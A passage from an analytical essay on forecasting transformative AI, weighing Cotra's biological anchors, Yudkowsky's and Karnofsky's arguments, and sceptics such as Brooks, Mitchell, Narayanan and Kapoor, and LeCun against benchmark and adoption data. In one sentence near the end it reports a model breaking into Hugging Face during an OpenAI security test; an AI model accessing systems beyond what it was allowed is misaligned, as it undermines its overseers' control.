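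Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. The argument is strong against Moravec, who assumed that hardware matching the brain would be enough. It is weaker against Cotra's neural-network anchors, which take model size from biology but the amount of training data from measurements of real networks.

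Those measurements apply only to one method, and methods have changed before. When Moravec was writing, a chess program searched through possible moves without a long training phase. In 2007 the winners of a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged the outputs of 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to turn much more computing power into much better results. A forecaster at either time would have extrapolated from the wrong method. Yudkowsky thought three decades was plenty of time for methods to change again.

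He also found the date suspicious because it fit a joke the writer Charles Platt had made in the 1980s, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report put it at about 2050.

### An upper bound on the date

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed that nobody is likely to build transformative AI in the way the report describes. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that the forecast is useful anyway. If brute-force training becomes affordable in some year, developers will by then have used either that method or a cheaper one. Let T₁ be the date when brute force works and T the date when the first method of any kind works. T can't be later than T₁, so for any year y

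P(T ≤ y) ≥ P(T₁ ≤ y)

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He wanted to persuade people who assumed it was not close, and he thought a rough model was a better guide than their intuition. He did not think the model should change the mind of anyone who expected transformative AI sooner for other reasons.

The inequality holds whatever the more efficient method is, but it gives a date only if brute force works at all and compute is the main obstacle. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work. He expected the exact GPT design to level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", perhaps where GPT-4 would be. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. So far Karnofsky looks closer to right, since companies have gone far beyond GPT-4 while still using transformers. But they have also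 changed how they train these models, so Yudkowsky's narrower claim about the exact design remains untested.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra saying that other methods should make the model's probabilities too low, but that obstacles it leaves out, such as a lack of suitable data, tend to make them too high. She therefore read the result as "a rough central estimate", which is a bolder claim than an upper bound and more vulnerable to Yudkowsky's objection.

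On the earlier failures, Karnofsky replied that Moravec had done impressively well compared with people who dismissed the subject. This is generous, because if human-level AI arrives in 2035, it will have taken 47 years from 1988, more than twice the 22 that Moravec predicted. But someone who took his forecast seriously would still have been better prepared than someone who expected nothing for centuries. Karnofsky also answered the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away by noting that his own median was 40 years away and that some people who had studied the same report expected 15 or less.

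### How the inputs turned out

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's later model with data from Epoch AI, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast. She had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of budgets and hardware prices were fairly close, although she ignored the trend towards longer training runs. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but it tripled annually. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the total error.

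Cotra's decision to slow the historical rate explains only part of this. The historical rate, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of 68% a year and would have closed about a quarter of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Alexander thinks the main problem was the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the easy gains in basic image recognition, while the most advanced systems still had much more room to improve. The tripling is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues use a 4.5-month doubling time for software efficiency, which is more than sixfold growth a year.

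A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Starting from GPT-3 in mid-2020, effective compute would reach the median for each anchor in these years:

| Anchor | Growing 3.6-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁸ after adjustment | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon, 10³¹ | 2034 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
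| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The calculation assumes constant growth, whereas Cotra limited how far algorithms could improve, so her dates were later than those in the middle column. Faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by nine years, the same effect as making the compute requirement about 100,000 times smaller at her growth rate. Yet she gave the requirement a very wide distribution and used single values for algorithmic progress and the rate at which prices fall. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the report for this and called the model overconfident.

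On the faster path, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2024 without producing transformative AI, which is some evidence against that anchor. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because METR has shown that AI systems already complete tasks lasting well over a few seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training. If models trained mostly on short-horizon feedback can do work that takes people hours, that supports the short-horizon anchor. Effective compute on the faster path is still about a year from reaching that anchor's median.

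When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that the new date matches current expectations and takes this as encouraging for forecasters. The match is only weak confirmation, because people's current expectations come partly from watching the same trends. The forecast can't be properly tested until the AI it predicts exists.

Yudkowsky had questioned the faulty input in 2021. He calculated that Cotra's rate implied only a 50-fold gain in efficiency since 2006, which would mean that someone using 2006 techniques with 50 times the computing power could have matched the systems of 2021. He found this absurd, and later data suggest he was right. But he also expected a change of method too large to treat as a faster rate of improvement, and Alexander sees none so far, even counting reasoning models. Nobody had agreed beforehand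 what would count as a new method. Yudkowsky's example of a smaller shift was mixture-of-experts, in which only part of a network processes each input. He didn't expect it to succeed, but many leading models now use it.

### What an unknown method rules out

Yudkowsky's objection resembles an older argument by the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

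This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. No one in 1988 could have described the transformer completely without inventing it. But a forecaster can sometimes predict when discoveries will come without knowing what they will be. The image-recognition models that Hernandez and Brown studied became more efficient at a fairly regular pace, and someone who had measured the early gains could have estimated the later ones without knowing any of the new techniques. The method works when there are many similar discoveries to count, but it can't predict when a single missing idea with no predecessors will arrive, because there is no rate to measure.

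Popper's argument also allows probabilities, since a probability can express ignorance about a discovery without describing it. He accepted predictions about what would happen under stated conditions, and Cotra's forecast is roughly of this kind, because it depends on methods like those of 2020 being good enough. Yudkowsky thought people could predict that human-level AI would come eventually but could rarely date such a novelty more than two years ahead. Even so, he had a rough probability for the date, since he considered Cotra's dates too late and once, not entirely seriously, took even odds on 2030.

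Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, was more specific about the unknown method in 2025. He argued that language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that the human brain learns in a fairly simple way that nobody has yet worked out. Early AI systems that learned this way might look useless beside language models and attract little attention, but they could then quickly overtake every other system without needing enormous amounts of hardware.

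If Byrnes is right, the training compute needed may be close to the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what GPT-3 took. Companies have been able to afford that for years, so the date would depend on when somebody thinks of the right method. Falling hardware prices and METR's time horizon would not show how close that discovery was, and nobody could infer the speed of takeoff from the fairly smooth progress of language models.

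The present trend still matters even if Byrnes is right. Better language models could help researchers find the missing method, and the money they attract pays for more people to look for it. His argument also rests on a claim about the brain that neuroscientists have not settled. He gives a good reason not to use progress in language models to measure how far the field still has to go, but that is compatible with a wide range of dates, including early ones.

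### Adding the doubt to a forecast

A forecaster can handle this doubt by making two forecasts and weighting them. Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone gives a 70% chance that present methods will be enough for human-level AI, and in that case a 40% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030. They give the remaining 30% to the possibility that it needs a new method, with a 12% chance of arriving by then. All these numbers are invented. The combined probability is

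0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.316

or about 32%. Even someone who split the weight equally would get 26%. Doubt about present methods therefore lowers the forecast for 2030, but it can't take it below 12% unless the forecaster also has a reason to think a new method would take longer. Someone who agreed with Byrnes about the method and expected a breakthrough soon might replace the 12% with 50%, and the combined figure would rise to 43%.

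Doubt about whether present methods will suffice affects the 90% date much more than the median. If the chance of success stays the same from year to year within each case, present methods alone give a median of mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2045. Including the possible need for a new method moves the median to 2034 and the 90% date to 2063.

The weights should also change over time. The probability that 2030 ends without human-level AI is 60% if present methods are enough and 88% if they are not. If that happens, the weight on present methods should fall from 70% to 61% by Bayes' rule.

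## Sceptics who say early success misleads

Some sceptics would consider the 30% weight on a new method in that example low. Others object more to the assumption that capable AI would soon change the world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early success is no evidence of a continuous path to human-level AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warn against inferring broad ability from strong performance on one task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may keep improving quickly but think the economy will take decades to absorb it. By late 2026 many of the sceptics' examples from language and mathematics were out of date, but most of their claims about robots and adoption still held.

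### Dreyfus and the first step

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, explains that Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. The fallacy is to believe that a single continuous path leads from the earliest programs to human-level AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as a step towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but only as far as the top of the tree. AI progress could level off in the same way, and if it follows a logistic curve, the early points reveal little about where that will happen.

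AI researchers have long read too much into early success. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a person can do within twenty years. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something like a science-fiction robot within ten or fifteen years. The programs of the time handled small, tidy problems, and governments cut funding in the 1970s once their limits became clear. Expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, also proved limited in the 1980s. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that nobody had written down.

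Dreyfus was less reliable about particular tasks. He doubted that searching through moves on faster machines could produce a chess champion, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Mitchell notes that people hailed the win as the first step of an AI revolution. But Deep Blue's method led to nothing much more general, so chess was a good example of his brother's comparison between early AI success and climbing a tree to reach the moon.

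One success is weak evidence of a continuous path, but a long run of successes is stronger. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that present methods lead all the way to human-level AI, and otherwise expects them to fail at one of ten obstacles, each equally likely. That 50% rises only to 53% after the methods clear one obstacle, and to 77% after they clear seven.

Dreyfus would probably have denied that the ten obstacles are equally likely to be fatal. He thought the real barrier was common sense, and if every failed method stops there, clearing the other nine obstacles proves nothing. The first-step fallacy is therefore a good warning against treating all progress as progress towards one goal, but it can't show that present methods will fail. To show that, a sceptic has to name the obstacle and describe what clearing it would look like.

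### Performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) argues that people mistake an AI system's performance for competence. In his example, a person who can describe a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible. People assume the same of a program that labels the photograph correctly, but the labelling programs of 2017 couldn't answer such questions. Brooks later added that most successful AI systems have a human somewhere in the loop whose intelligence makes up for the system's gaps, and that engineers need decades to find and fix all the special cases.

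During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, met more than 7,000 dead traffic lights in one day. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that Waymo didn't have enough staff for the number of requests. Passengers on an ordinary day would not have known how much the cars relied on human help.

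Mitchell gives reasons why people misjudge the competence of machines. Things people do without effort, such as walking down a crowded pavement, are often the hardest for machines, while mathematics and board games have been relatively easy for them. The names researchers give to tests also mislead people. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a program beats the average human score, and newspapers report that computers read better than people, but the program may have learned only statistical shortcuts that happen to work on that test.

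In 2021 Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder to build than expected. Progress on them since then has been uneven. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and AI companions are now common enough that psychologists worry about them. Self-driving taxis operate in several American cities with human support, but housekeeping robots have barely progressed beyond vacuum cleaners. Today's language models can also answer all of Brooks's questions about frisbees.

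Brooks has done more than most sceptics to make his views testable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded them every year since. The right-hand column gives his assessments, mostly from his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
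| A conversational agent with long-term context | In the lab no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Fluent, but without long-term context |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Five major cities in 2025, ten expected in 2026 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | In the lab no earlier than 2026, affordable no earlier than 2035 | No lab demonstration |
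| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

This is a respectable record, particularly on robots, where many companies had promised much more. But Brooks gives himself too much credit for language models, which are a form of deep learning. And "no earlier than" predictions can fail only if the technology comes early. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots while other companies raise money for humanoid ones.

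He admits that SpaceX surprised him. Its Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, so the total grew by about 38% a year. A company can therefore deploy complex hardware much faster than an experienced sceptic expects, though he thinks SpaceX is exceptional.

### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The best test of the performance argument is a benchmark on which shortcuts don't help. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to be such a benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. In June 2024 Chollet told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted a language model would score 80% within a year. Six months later OpenAI's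 o3 scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted this as a real advance, but thought o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning and so wasn't an ordinary language model.

Later versions of ARC-AGI provide some evidence for both sides. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI test of abstract reasoning but only 0.37% on this one, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both. This is the gap between performance and competence that Brooks described.

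The gap then closed quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, the text it can refer to as it works. The 63% score is the fairer comparison with other models, but the 99.9% score shows that much of the remaining weakness was in the software around the model, which engineers can change. Brooks's warning was correct about what a score means when it appears, but anyone who inferred from it that the missing ability was far off would have been wrong within six months.

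AI also progressed faster than predicted on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original problems written by mathematicians. When it appeared in November 2024, AI systems solved less than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder tier, on which the best system scored about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones, but errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

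Tao was too cautious, but the result does little to weaken Mitchell's argument, because she had already listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines. A robot that could tidy a stranger's kitchen would be stronger evidence against scepticism like hers.

### AI as normal technology

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, doesn't depend on any weakness in the models. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, and so possibly transformative. They divide the route from research to economic change into four stages, which Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate with examples like these:

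| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Research |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model useful and reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | How fast people learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, rules and laws |

Progress in the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the electrification of factories. Manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. At first, they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work. An IMF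 (2025) article cites similar findings by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts on steam, which raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says he thinks software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of large-scale use. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, he replied that people had always mistakenly thought their own time was different.

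Historical comparisons of this kind have the same weakness as Hanson's growth modes, because there are few cases and they differ greatly. Electrification required new buildings and machines, whereas a company can start using a new language model the day it comes out. But most of the delay in electrification came from working out how to organise production, and AI doesn't obviously make that quicker.

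Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less sympathetic, because they aren't predicting that capabilities will stall. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025 and declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, which also makes it hard to refute.

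They think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although they doubt that even this would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They are also developing tests to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Any delay between agents passing those tests and transforming a field would have to come from something other than capability, and if there were no delay, the thesis would fail.

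Their most specific prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion part already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so this doesn't quite refute the prediction.

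### Bottlenecks and adoption

AI has advanced furthest in programming, which also offers the clearest evidence of bottlenecks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

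A simple calculation shows how these figures could fit together. Suppose a share s of the work behind each release is coding, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release becomes

(1 − s) + s/2.8

of what it was. Releases rise by 30% if this equals 1/1.3, which makes s about 36%. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because design, testing and decisions would take up all the remaining time. This is a rough guide, since more activity isn't the same as faster work and 180% is the top of the study's range. The limit would also disappear if AI took over testing and design, as companies are trying to arrange.

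The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI rose from about 18% to 22% in the eight months between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. Both the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discuss this rise. If adoption follows a logistic curve that ends with every firm, at that pace it would reach 50% in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. That would be fast compared with electricity, but a firm can answer "yes" whether one employee uses a chatbot or the whole business has been reorganised.

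ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the common view that this proves unprecedented adoption. They say it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, and that trying an app is very different from changing how one works. In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, which had spread faster than the personal computer, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

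One of their examples can also support the opposite conclusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Slow adoption that looked like a result of human habits was partly due to a badly designed menu, which OpenAI fixed with a single update. Laws and professional standards won't change that easily, but the episode suggests that product design causes some of the slowness.

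### Where the delays may not apply

An AI that could do a whole job might also do much of the work of helping firms adopt it. OpenAI now has engineers who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit its models into their operations. If AI could do those engineers' work, a shortage of them would no longer slow adoption. Firms might also need less reorganisation to use an AI that worked like a remote employee than they did to use electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the remaining obstacles are often coordination problems. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks, and a more capable AI wouldn't settle who has to approve and pay for the change.

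AI research avoids most of these delays. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, notes that in the *AI 2027* scenario superintelligence emerges largely inside one laboratory, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor progress depends on repeated feedback from real use. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and involves workflows they know better than anyone else's. Automating it also gives them a large competitive advantage and doesn't require them to persuade customers to reorganise.

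Evidence from Anthropic supports this reply. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. People still directed the work, so this is not the self-improvement that would most seriously threaten the thesis, but it is much closer to it than Narayanan and Kapoor's assessment implied.

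Even if research inside a laboratory is fast, the outside economy could still change slowly. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining special materials and getting regulatory approval all take time. But some dangers don't depend on adoption. A virus, for example, spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, since the effects might be gradual only at first.

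The most plausible outcome may be a mixture. Belshaw's *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* excerpts an article in which Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides suggest that AI could reach something like general intelligence in coding, text and video but remain a normal technology for physical tasks. The record so far looks much like this. Such a mixture implies that the speed of a takeoff could differ greatly between sectors, and that a single date for "transformative AI" would leave out most of what people need to know.

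### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks used in image recognition and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, makes the strongest claim about method. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, a learned representation of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions. He wants to train such models largely on video and has started a company to do it.

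One of his arguments applies the earlier arithmetic of multi-step tasks to language models, which write one token at a time. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a model would get 37% of its 1,000-token answers right and practically none of its 10,000-token ones. But current models complete tasks of hundreds of thousands of tokens. To finish a 500,000-token task half the time, a model could make only about 1.4 fatal errors per million tokens. More likely, most errors aren't fatal, because reasoning models can correct them.

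LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as a large language model gets from text. But bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn, because most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before. People blind from birth develop normal intelligence without that data. Developers also now train leading models on images and video as well as text, which reduces the contrast between models and children.

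LeCun has made at least one prediction that failed quickly. In early 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that describing a moving table is easier than controlling a robot beside one, and the slow progress of household robots is the best evidence for his view.

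Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, add that a language model's parameters don't change while people use it. The model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test in July 2026 learned nothing from doing so. Fixed parameters do limit what a model can learn during use, but this isn't an objection to an intelligence explosion, because a company can use what one model discovers when it trains another. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. If they're right, "surpassing human intelligence" is meaningless.

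LeCun's claim is hard to test because language models keep changing. If a company adds video, reinforcement learning and a long-term memory to a transformer, he could say that the company has abandoned the approach he criticised, while its developers could say that he was wrong about language models. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a language model, for example any system whose central component is a transformer trained mainly to predict tokens.

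The deciding test should involve months of learning and physical work. A system built on a language model could spend six months in an unfamiliar job, without its developers retraining it for that job, and then work in homes it had never seen. If it did as well as an ordinary new employee, LeCun would be wrong. He would be right if language models still failed after a further hundredfold increase in training compute, and a system built around a world model passed with no more compute than they had used. If both failed, the result would count against language models but wouldn't show that LeCun had found the right alternative.
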